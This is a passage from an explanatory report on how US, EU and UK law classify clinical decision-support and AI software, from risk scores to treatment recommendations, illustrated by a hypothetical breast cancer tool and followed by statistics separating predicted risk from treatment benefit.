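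In the antibiotic pair, the second program is under oversight because it uses spectroscopy data, not because it names a drug. These data come from analysing how a sample interacts with light and count as a signal, so the program fails criterion 1. The number of options also matters. Software that lists guideline-based tests and treatments for adults with symptoms of pneumonia meets criterion 3 and can be exempt by statute, whereas the program that names one antibiotic depends on discretion. MYCIN would probably be treated much like the single-antibiotic program today, because it worked from information the doctor entered and proposed one regimen first. For an infection that needed treatment within the hour, it would fail criterion 4 however clear its explanation was.

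The two programs that rank treatments, one for cancer and one for depression, are the most similar pair. Each compares the patient's diagnosis and demographics with a database of clinical studies and ranks approved treatments by reported outcomes. Neither decision is urgent, and both programs identify the data they take from the patient's record. The cancer program also identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, points to those that best match the patient, and gives the drugs' warnings. The depression program does not make the full reports available, and it identifies neither the best-matching studies nor the warnings. It is a device only because it omits this information, so its developer could presumably avoid regulation by adding it, without changing the ranking.

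None of these tests concerns whether patients do better when doctors follow the software. The FDA recommends that developers of exempt products describe their validation results, but it does not have to approve those results before the product goes on sale, so the oncologist has to judge them. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the agency had at times been too conservative about low-risk software. They also warn that risk scores may endanger patients if they are not properly validated, and question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of safety.

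### The breast cancer tool under the criteria

The following results are likely if the oncologist enters all the data from written reports, the decision can wait a week, and the developer discloses everything criterion 4 calls for.

| Version | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk under usual care | Device, probably tolerated | Resembles the cardiovascular and lung transplant examples |
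| 2. Risk under each treatment | Unclear | Compares options, but each figure is also a risk score |
| 3. Unranked list | Exempt | Gives the clinician options |
| 4. Ranked list | Exempt | Resembles the ranked list of cancer drugs |
| 5. Single recommendation | Device, probably regulated | Drug B and standard treatment alone are also reasonable |
| 6. Order placed without review | Device, regulated | Replaces the clinician's judgement |

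Version 2 is arguably the most useful of the six, but none of the FDA's examples quite matches it. A cautious developer might ask the agency whether it regulates this version as a device, or add a list of treatment options and hope that the figures count as supporting information.

The difference between versions 4 and 5 gives developers an easy way to avoid device regulation. If the company shows drug B in smaller type below drug A, a single recommendation becomes a ranked list. A busy oncologist may choose drug A either way. The FDA could still object that the company intends the software to direct her judgement, but it would have to show that intent from the design or the company's claims.

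The statute defines each criterion by what the software is for, and US regulators can use a company's marketing as evidence of that purpose. A website offering to "find the women who need drug A" could therefore count against version 1, despite its modest label. A hospital protocol that gives drug A to every woman who scores above 15% is harder to account for under this test, because the developer may not know about it. The software can remain a tolerated risk score even though that hospital uses its output as a single treatment recommendation.

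### The August 2026 discussion paper

The four criteria suit software with a predictable kind of output. A conversational system built on generative AI may give a risk in one reply and name a drug in the next. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a request for comment on how it might regulate such devices. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, changes no policy, and does not address whether the agency already has the legal powers it would need. Comments closed on 19 October.

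The paper proposes to assess risk on two axes. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on the first, which measures how directive or autonomous a function is:

- Non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
- Information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
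- Action under a health professional's supervision.
- Fully autonomous action, such as prescribing a drug with nobody checking.

The second axis measures the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in a stroke patient. Software that only gives information can also rank high. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares companies' FDA submissions, cites the FDA paper's example, in which advice on adjusting a dose of long-acting insulin ranks above advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash.

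The first axis comes much closer to the distinction between prognosis and recommendation than criterion 3 does. Version 1 of the breast cancer tool would be non-directive, version 5 action-directing, and version 6 fully autonomous. The lists would fall between non-directive and action-directing, since the FDA suggests that directiveness may be a continuum. The FDA is also considering how to assess a conversation that starts with general information and becomes more directive. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a directive answer less directive.

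The FDA could still rank prognostic software as risky. It is considering placing functions that analyse laboratory tests, measurements or signals higher on the second axis, because users often cannot check the basis for the result. It may do the same for software that patients use themselves.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the FDA's paper leaves the decision support policy unchanged and that the two frameworks do not match exactly. Developers must therefore still work through the four criteria first. Crowell & Moring nevertheless advises companies to reconsider if they had concluded that their generative AI tools fell outside the FDA's jurisdiction or under its enforcement discretion.

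#### Testing software as if it were a trainee doctor

No one can test a conversational system on every question a user might ask. Medical schools and licensing boards have a similar problem with doctors, and they use exams, supervised practice and later reassessment to address it. The FDA is considering a similar "competency-based" evaluation, in which developers would test the finished product as patients or clinicians would use it, rather than the underlying AI model alone.

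The first stage, benchmarking, would work like an exam. Innolitics lists ten elements, and developers would choose among them according to the product's use and risk. The elements include recognising emergencies, staying within the intended use, avoiding false confidence on contested questions, calculating doses, and performing consistently across groups of patients. Over-caution can also count against a product, because sending everybody to the emergency department does harm too.

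The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take any of five forms:

- Running the product on past patients' data.
- "Shadow deployment", in which it runs in a working clinic but staff never see its outputs.
- Trials with actors playing patients.
- Review of real cases by clinicians.
- A prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

The choice of method matters a lot for software that recommends treatment. Shadow deployment could show how often the breast cancer tool would have advised drug A, but not how oncologists would respond to the advice or whether women would do better. The FDA also suggests comparing open-ended answers with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with "a median clinician in practice". Matching the median clinician is a low standard where ordinary practice is as poor as the 1972 antibiotic study found.

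In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) finds the proposed methods reasonable but thinks the two stages are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do, under new names. She also says the paper does not explain how developers should write design requirements for a product whose outputs vary, even though the pass marks would follow from those requirements.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, which would reduce costs for the kind of company it serves. Lenz points out that the FDA has offered a similar trade in earlier guidance but, in her firm's experience, has been reluctant to make it.

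#### Responses to the two axes

Patients, providers and device companies all sent comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely varied advice.

*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) broadly supports the axes, calling the structure "a meaningful conceptual advance". The Chamber, a business federation, wants the FDA to refine the structure and use it to guide risk management and the evidence the agency expects. It also asks the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the statutory definition. This would protect the exemption for ranked lists, even when generative AI produces them.

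Lawyers who advise device companies have found larger gaps. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) observes that the axes do not help a developer work out whether a function is a device. The FDA's paper also does not set out how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the existing Classes I, II and III, which run from low to high risk. A company can therefore place its product on the grid without learning which requirements apply.

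Lenz compares the axes with ISO 14971, device makers' risk management standard, which combines the severity of harm with its probability. She reasons that less human oversight makes a wrong output more likely to cause harm. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because the probability of harm also depends on how often the output is wrong. An inaccurate tool and an accurate one with the same function would occupy the same place on the grid, and only testing would distinguish them.

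### Health records and discrimination

Two other sets of federal rules can apply to the same software whether or not it is a device. Neither separates prediction from recommendation.

The first covers electronic health records. The federal health department runs a programme that certifies record systems, and hospitals need certified systems to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. The department's 2024 certification rule, HTI-1, defines a predictive tool as one that learns relationships from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". A tool that learns this way therefore falls into the same category whether it estimates a 20% risk or recommends adding drug A.

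An electronic health record company that supplies such a tool must let users see 31 items of information about it, including its intended use, its training data, and the results of tests for validity and fairness. The rule sets no minimum accuracy. The company does not have to provide this information for tools that a hospital buys from someone else.

In December 2025 the department proposed dropping these disclosure requirements, so a buyer should check whether a final rule has followed before relying on them. Even if they are dropped, a developer who wants the Cures Act exemption has to satisfy criterion 4, which calls for some of the same information.

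The second rule implements section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Since May 2025 it has required hospitals and other covered organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their "patient care decision support tools" use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. The definition covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, automated or not, so it includes paper scores as well as AI systems.

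All six versions of the breast cancer tool use the patient's age, so a hospital using any of them would have to include it in its review. The rule does not ban age as an input, and removing age would probably make the predictions worse. But if the tool overestimated survival in older women, as PREDICT 3.1 did in the Dutch study, the hospital would have reason to check whether those women were missing out on treatment. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 regulation that concern gender identity but left the section on decision tools in place. Hospitals should confirm that the section is still in force before they design a review around it.

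## European and international rules: how risk scores and treatment advice are classed

Under European law, prognosis is one of the purposes that make software a medical device, and there is no counterpart to the US exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. A developer who takes the breast cancer tool to Europe therefore cannot avoid device law by ranking the options. The developer's main task is to find the tool's risk class, which determines whether an outside body must assess it before sale. Regulators use an international grid from 2014 to interpret the European classes.

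### The international grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, publishes common recommendations that have no legal force until a country adopts them. Its grid for classifying software combines the seriousness of the patient's condition with the role the software's information plays in the decision about care. FDA's *Global Approach to Software as a Medical Device* describes four resulting categories, based on the level of impact on patients or public health, with Category IV having the highest impact.

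| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

The IMDRF (2014) explained the columns in slides it presented that August. Software treats if it provides therapy to the body. It drives management if it helps a clinician use medicines safely and effectively, reach a definitive diagnosis or spot early signs of disease. It informs if it sets out options or gathers relevant clinical information.

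Version 3 of the breast cancer tool, which gives an unranked list, informs management. Version 4 probably does too, although its ranking steers the oncologist more than a plain list does. Version 5, which recommends adding drug A, drives management. Version 6 comes closest to treating, even though the order passes through a pharmacist and a nurse before it reaches the patient.

Versions 1 and 2 are harder to place. In an earlier draft, presented in March, the IMDRF (2014) classed software that aids in "predicting or risk scoring" as driving management. The August slides do not mention risk scores. If the draft was right, software that shows only "20%" ranks above software that lists drugs. One possible reason for this seemingly odd ranking is that an oncologist could write down the three options from memory but would have to rely on the software for the risk, which she could not work out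 in her head.

The choice of row matters as much as the choice of column, because moving up a row usually raises the category by one, as does moving from informing to driving. Early breast cancer can kill, which suggests the "critical" row, but the treatment decision can wait a week and most patients survive, which suggests "serious". A longer IMDRF document (2025) builds on the grid with a table of features for describing software and examples that link those features to risk.

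### Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, known as the Medical Device Regulation, lists "prediction" and "prognosis" as medical purposes, alongside diagnosis and treatment. Version 1 is therefore a device. The regulation sorts devices into four classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of class I software can usually declare for itself that the product complies. The maker of software in class IIa or above must first have it examined by a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated to assess devices.

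Under Rule 11, software that provides "information which is used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if the decision could cause death or an irreversible deterioration. A separate paragraph of the rule covers software that monitors bodily processes, and all other software is class I.

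The class therefore depends on what the decision could do to the patient, and a risk score can lead to the same decision as a recommendation. If version 1 overestimates a woman's risk and her oncologist prescribes drug A as a result, she suffers the same side effects as if version 5 had wrongly recommended adding the drug. If either version errs the other way, she goes without a drug that might have prevented a recurrence. Labelling the score "for information only" would not help the developer much, because Rule 11 covers information used in treatment decisions. To argue for class I, the developer would have to say that nobody should use the score to choose a treatment, and oncologists would then have little reason to buy it.

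Taken literally, Rule 11 would put most cancer software in class III, since a wrong decision about cancer treatment can be fatal. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) avoids this result. The group consists of representatives of the member states, and people usually call the guidance MDCG 2019-11. According to RAPS, it interprets Rule 11 as combining the significance of the information with the patient's condition, which are the two dimensions of the IMDRF grid. It then assigns a European class to each of the nine boxes:

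- Class III: software that treats or diagnoses in a critical condition.
- Class IIb: software that drives management in a critical condition, or treats or diagnoses in a serious one.
- Class IIa: the other six boxes.

No box is class I. One of the guidance's examples closely resembles version 4. It is software that ranks chemotherapy options for people with a BRCA mutation, an inherited change that raises the risk of breast cancer. The guidance places this software in class IIa, which is hard to reconcile with the literal text of Rule 11, because the wrong chemotherapy can cause irreversible harm. The guidance is not legally binding, so a cautious notified body could ask for a higher class.

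The current version of the guidance dates from June 2025. In a consultancy's commentary, *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, Sobande (2025) found useful clarifications but no substantive changes. Buyers may still see decision support software with a class I label because some of it entered the market under the earlier directive. Its makers have until the end of 2028 to move it to the new class if they have met certain conditions.

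Rule 11 may change. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission published a *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) to simplify the device rules. Its annexes would amend the part of the device regulation that contains Rule 11. Because the proposal aims to reduce the burden on manufacturers, any change to software classes is more likely to lower them than raise them. The Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal, and a developer should classify under the existing rule unless an adopted text has replaced it.

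### Snitem: prescribing software as a device

In November 2014 the French government issued a decree that required certification for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. The national health authority set the conditions. Among other things, the software had to show prices, let doctors prescribe by generic name, carry no advertising and disclose who had paid for its development.

Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, and Philips France asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul parts of the decree. Agence Europe's *Advocate General says medical prescription assistance software are medical devices* reported that Philips sold software for anaesthesia and resuscitation that used a patient's own data to detect side effects, drug interactions and excessive doses. Snitem and Philips argued that some of this software already had a CE mark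 as a medical device, which shows that a product meets EU requirements, so France could not demand a second approval. The Conseil d'État asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether software could be a medical device if it never acts on the human body.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* answered yes. The court examined two conditions, the software's purpose and its action. The manufacturer must intend a specifically medical purpose, so use in a hospital is not enough. Software meets this condition if it compares a patient's data with the drugs the doctor is considering and automatically looks for contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. The court gave three examples of software that does not:

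- software that only archives, collects and transmits data;
- software that only tells the doctor the generic equivalent of a drug;
- software that repeats the contraindications in the manufacturer's instructions.

The court held that software need not act directly in or on the body. EU legislators had focused on the software's purpose, and requiring direct action would have excluded much of the software they meant to cover.

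Once a prescribing function has its CE mark, the product can circulate throughout the EU without further certification of that function. If a product combines medical device modules with other modules, only the device modules need the mark, and the manufacturer must identify them.

Minssen, Mimler and Mak describe the judgment as the court's first on whether stand-alone software is a medical device. It concerned a 1993 directive that the Medical Device Regulation has replaced, but current guidance still separates software that processes a patient's data from software that only stores or retrieves information.

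Philips's software only checked the drug the doctor had chosen, but that checking function was still a device. It left more to the doctor than any of the breast cancer tool's treatment recommendations would. A page in the tool that displays the leaflet for drug A would fall outside device law, but the law would cover a warning that drug A is unsafe for a particular woman because of her kidney results.

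EU law classes software by the manufacturer's intention, which leaves the same gap as in the United States. It infers that intention from the label, the instructions and the promotional material, so a hospital's own protocol for drug A does not affect the tool's status.

### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

Data protection law can take such a protocol into account, because a court can look at what the recipient does with a score. The leading case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that gives lenders the probability that a person will repay a loan. SCHUFA assigns the person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave like the others, much as a prognostic model does with patients.

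A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and a court in Wiesbaden referred her appeal to the CJEU.

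The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The court found that all these conditions were met. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that the processing was automated. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the German court, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

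The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the lender could not explain it because lenders generally do not know how the score works.

Such scoring is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

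Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding that German lenders almost always follow it. On that reasoning, a score from the same formula could be a decision at one lender and only information at another that relies on it less.

#### What would have to hold for a clinical score

The breast cancer tool would easily meet the condition on automated processing. The GDPR's definition of profiling expressly includes predictions about a person's health, and the calculation is automatic even if an oncologist types in the data.

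Prescribing records would help to show whether clinicians at a given hospital draw strongly on the score. Suppose a hospital's protocol gives drug A to women who score above 15%, and 98 in 100 of them receive it while almost nobody below 15% does. This looks like how the German banks behaved. Among the Australian men who took Artera's prostate test, by contrast, more than half of those with a positive result went without hormone therapy.

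The effect on the patient must also be significant. Chemotherapy has a significant effect, but a woman above the cut-off can refuse drug A after discussing it with her oncologist, while a woman below it may never hear of the drug. The woman below the cut-off is more like the refused borrower, so SCHUFA probably applies more readily to a score that withholds treatment than to one that leads to an offer. Transplant scores such as MELD are even closer to the borrower's case, because a patient far down the list is not offered the liver.

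It also matters who calculates the score. The gap that worried the CJEU arose because one company produced the score and another acted on it. A laboratory that runs a test and sends the result to a hospital, as Artera's does in the United States, would have a similar relationship with the hospital. If the hospital runs the software itself, a court could examine whether the hospital's treatment decision was solely automated. That would be hard to argue if an oncologist examined the patient, discussed the options and sometimes departed from the score, but not if the oncologist signed a pre-ticked form after ten seconds.

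If Article 22 did apply, a hospital would face stricter conditions than a lender because the GDPR gives health data special protection. The hospital would need the patient's explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with suitable safeguards. Agreeing to take drug A is not explicit consent to an automated decision about it. Patients could also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", which the hospital could supply only if the developer had provided it.

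### The AI Act: human oversight

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for software that uses artificial intelligence. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs a notified body's assessment. Rule 11 puts nearly all decision support software in class IIa or above, which requires that assessment, so an AI model that estimates a risk is high-risk, as is one that recommends a drug. The Act's definition of AI lists both predictions and recommendations as typical outputs. A simple formula with fixed weights may fall outside the definition, so two tools that both show "20%" could face different rules.

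The European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out the rules on human oversight. The provider, usually the developer, must build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice faults, interpret the output correctly and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that provide "information or recommendations" for human decisions. The duty therefore covers both version 1 and version 5.

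A hospital that uses the system is a "deployer". According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, lists further duties, such as keeping the system's automatic logs and ensuring that input data the hospital controls are relevant and representative. An oncologist who needed a manager's permission to depart from the tool's advice would hardly have the authority the Act requires.

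*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the law for making providers responsible for most of the work of preventing automation bias, although a system's design and the setting in which people use it can also cause the bias. A developer can put a warning in the manual, but the hospital decides how much time an oncologist has for each patient. The paper also expects the duty to be hard to enforce because it concerns awareness. An inspector can check that staff attended a training course, but cannot easily tell whether a doctor was aware of automation bias when she signed an order.

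#### Dates in force

None of these oversight duties yet binds makers of AI medical devices or the hospitals that use them. The duties were due to apply to such devices in August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them by a year.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which the 2026 regulation has since weakened |
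| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses that the Act lists separately, including emergency patient triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026 and the others were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

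The postponement gives developers a reason to launch before August 2028. If at least one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before then, the company can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A developer could therefore release version 1 in July 2028 and sell it unchanged for years, though turning it into version 5 would probably count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities, such as public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 in any case.

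The duties may also be reduced before they apply. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that makers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. This power covers the design duties in Article 14 but not the hospital's duties in Article 26. The Commission's proposal to revise the device rules could go further, because it would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to a part of that list where most of the Act does not apply directly. If medical devices were moved there too, hospitals would also lose their direct duties under Article 26, unless device law imposed them.

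### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has two sets of device rules. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation, so the changes that the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes would matter there. Great Britain has kept the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the older EU directives, including the one at issue in Snitem.

Those directives contain no equivalent of Rule 11, and under them much decision support software falls into class I. A British developer may therefore be able to declare for itself that versions 1 and 5 comply, while both would need a notified body in France. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, has planned to raise the classes for software and bring them closer to the IMDRF grid, so a developer should confirm which rules apply on the launch date. SCHUFA does not bind British courts,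 because the CJEU decided it after the United Kingdom had left the EU.

### The breast cancer tool in Europe

The likely EU classes below follow the MDCG guidance. They assume that the developer sells the tool to help oncologists choose a treatment.

| Version | Role in the IMDRF grid | Class if the condition is serious | Class if it is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk under usual care | Informs or drives | IIa | IIa or IIb |
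| 2. Risk under each treatment | Informs or drives | IIa | IIa or IIb |
| 3. Unranked list | Informs | IIa | IIa |
| 4. Ranked list | Informs | IIa | IIa |
| 5. Single recommendation | Drives | IIa | IIb |
| 6. Order placed without review | Treats | IIb | III |

If early breast cancer counts as serious, the first five versions are all in class IIa, and moving from prognosis to recommendation does not change the class. If it counts as critical, a single recommendation rises to class IIb, and a risk score may too. A notified body following Rule 11 literally could put any of the six versions in class III. Every version needs a notified body, and every version that uses AI would become high-risk in August 2028 unless it was already on the market.

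Adding drug B in smaller type helps the developer much less under EU rules than under American ones. At best it lowers version 5 from class IIb to IIa, and a notified body still has to assess the product. The developer must also have clinical evidence for the product's claimed purpose, so version 5 needs more evidence than version 1 even when both are in the same class.

The hospital built version 1 into its ordering system, with a 15% protocol and a pre-ticked box for drug A. This does not change the class of the developer's software, but it increases the hospital's own exposure under the GDPR, because staff almost always follow the protocol and the court in SCHUFA relied on that kind of fact. The hospital could reduce that exposure by removing the tick, offering women just below 15% a discussion of the drug, and recording why oncologists depart from the protocol. Whether a harmed patient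 could claim compensation is a separate question that depends on national law and the EU Product Liability Directive.

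## Checking whether a predicted risk justifies a treatment

Deciding whether a woman with a predicted 20% risk of recurrence should take drug A requires weighing evidence of the drug's effect against its harms. The software's device class determines who examines it before sale, but not whether she should take the drug.

### Risk, risk under a treatment, and treatment effect

Let X be everything the software takes into account about a patient, such as her age and the size of her tumour. Let Y be 1 if the cancer returns within ten years and 0 if it does not. The average of Y among patients with the same X, written E[Y|X], is the share of them whose cancer returns within ten years. Y(0) is the outcome a patient would have on standard treatment alone, and Y(1) is the outcome she would have if she also took drug A.

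- The prognostic estimate is E[Y|X], the risk under usual care. In the breast cancer tool it is 20%.
- The prediction under a stated treatment is E[Y(a)|X], where a names the treatment. It is 22% for standard treatment alone (a = 0) and 17% with drug A (a = 1).
- The treatment effect is E[Y(1) − Y(0)|X], which is 17% minus 22%, or −5 percentage points. Clinicians usually drop the minus sign and speak of a benefit of five points.

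The 20% is a weighted average of the relapse rates for past patients with and without drug A (0.4 × 17% plus 0.6 × 22%), and nobody can work out the two rates from that average alone. The result would also be 20% if the drug did nothing and both groups relapsed at 20%, or if it did harm and the rates were 26% with the drug and 16% without.

The average also moves when prescribing changes. If nine in ten women took drug A, 17.5% would relapse, although neither the disease nor the drug had changed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) calls models learned from such pooled records "brittle" for this reason. Predictions under a stated treatment are less affected by changes in prescribing.

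The obvious remedy is to split the records by treatment and compare the two groups. For the difference to equal the treatment effect, Liu and colleagues explain, several conditions must hold:

- Consistency: the outcome on record is the one that the named treatment would produce. This fails if "drug A" covers two very different doses.
- No interference: one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome. This is usually safe for cancer drugs and false for vaccines.
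- Overlap: patients of every kind had some chance of getting each treatment.
- Unconfoundedness: among patients with the same X, the choice of treatment was as good as random. This fails if oncologists gave drug A to women who looked fit and nobody recorded fitness.

A randomised trial meets the last condition by design, which is why trials matter so much here. But even a perfect trial cannot show the drug's effect on one woman, because she either takes it or does not. Researchers instead estimate the average effect among people who share her characteristics (Schuessler, Sverdrup and Tibshirani, 2025, *Statistical Learning for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*). The "five points" on her screen is such an average.

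### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained several models to estimate a pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. One method produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a real pattern in which pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients, because they usually went straight to intensive care and the treatment there worked so well. Their predicted risk under usual care, E[Y|X], was therefore low. But the admission decision depended on E[Y(home)|X], their risk if the hospital sent them home, which was much higher. A hospital that followed the model would have withdrawn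 the care that kept their risk low, and patients could have died even though the model's predictions were accurate.

Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those asthma patients would also have received intensive care. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86 at ranking patients, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The team still rejected the networks because they had surely learned the asthma pattern too, and nobody could see what else they had learned. Logistic regression made the same mistake, but the researchers could find the weight on asthma and change it.

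Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 patients from the project, and asthma again appeared protective in the model. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for similar reasons. The researchers propose repairing such a model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand.

Deleting or raising the asthma term makes the model safer, but the model still does not estimate risk at home. Deleting the term treats asthma as irrelevant, and raising it substitutes an expert's guess. If nearly every asthma patient went to hospital, the records contain almost no evidence of how such patients fare elsewhere. The overlap condition fails, and more records of the same kind would not help.

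The intensive-care explanation is a judgement by the project's doctors, who thought it was probably right, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. They added that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble and seek help sooner. Some of the apparent protection may therefore come from getting care earlier.

Caruana (2022) argues in a slide presentation that the original model was correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many policyholders will die under the care they will actually get, so the low predicted risk for patients with asthma does not need correcting here.

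### High risk with little to gain

Suppose an oncologist can add drug C to the treatment of two groups of women. The drug seriously harms 4% of those who take it in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of recurrence without drug C | 40% | 15% |
| Risk of recurrence with drug C | 38% | 7% |
| Recurrences prevented per 100 women | 2 | 8 |
| Serious harms per 100 women | 4 | 4 |
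| Place when ranked by risk | First | Second |
| Place when ranked by benefit | Second | First |

If the clinic can treat 1,000 women, choosing those with the highest predicted risk prevents 20 recurrences, while choosing those with the highest expected benefit prevents 80. Forty women suffer serious harm either way. A protocol that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, like the one at the hospital with the breast cancer tool, would give drug C to all of group A and nobody in group B.

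Whether the drug is worth taking at all depends on how bad a serious harm is compared with a recurrence. Call that weight w. A weight of 1 means that the two are equally bad, and a weight of 2 means that one harm is as bad as two recurrences. The drug pays when

benefit > w × rate of serious harm.

For group A this means 2 > 4w, so the drug is worth taking only if a serious harm counts for less than half a recurrence. For group B it means 8 > 4w, so the harm must count for less than two recurrences. If a woman considers a serious harm and a recurrence equally bad, drug C is worth taking in group B but not in group A. If she gives the harm a weight of 0.4, the drug is worth taking in either group, and at a weight of 3 it is worth taking in neither. A trial cannot determine w, because w depends on how bad the patient considers a serious harm compared with a recurrence.

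Every threshold of benefit implies a weight for harm relative to benefit, even if the people who set it never stated one. The Cambridge Breast Unit's bands for chemotherapy have limits at 3 and 5 percentage points of benefit. If a hospital applied them to a drug that seriously harms 4% of patients, the lower limit would imply that one harm counts as much as 0.75 of a prevented event, and the upper limit would imply 1.25. A single threshold is a simplification because patients' values differ and harms probably vary with risk, as Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in the explanation published with *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement*. If women in group A were frailer and drug C harmed 8% of them, its harms would cancel its benefit if each harm counted as much as a quarter of a recurrence.

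About a fifth of breast cancers have high levels of a protein called HER2, which Schuessler and colleagues give as an example of a factor that is both prognostic and predictive. High HER2 levels raise the risk of relapse and are associated with resistance to chemotherapy, but they also make tumours more sensitive to drugs that target HER2. A woman at high risk of relapse can therefore benefit less from one drug and more from another.

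Ranking patients by risk can still be defended. Liu and colleagues note that helping the people in greatest need fits common ideas of fairness, even when others would gain more, provided that an institution makes the choice openly. This argument has some force for a scarce treatment that clearly helps, such as a liver transplant, but much less for a toxic drug that barely works, because a patient's great need doesn't make the drug worth taking.

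### When risk is a good guide

Suppose drug C lowers every woman's risk by a fifth. Group A's risk falls from 40% to 32%, a benefit of 8 percentage points, and group B's falls from 15% to 12%, a benefit of 3. Ranking the groups by risk gives the same order as ranking them by benefit.

In this case a threshold of risk can stand in for a threshold of benefit. The benefit is the relative reduction r multiplied by the risk without treatment, so the drug pays when

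risk without treatment > w × rate of serious harm ÷ r.

With a weight of 1, a harm rate of 4% and a relative reduction of 20%, the threshold is 20%. If the true relative reduction were only 10%, the threshold would be 40%. A cut-off such as "treat above 15%" therefore means little without a stated relative reduction, harm rate and weight. It also has to apply to the risk without the drug, which is not what the tool's 20% represents.

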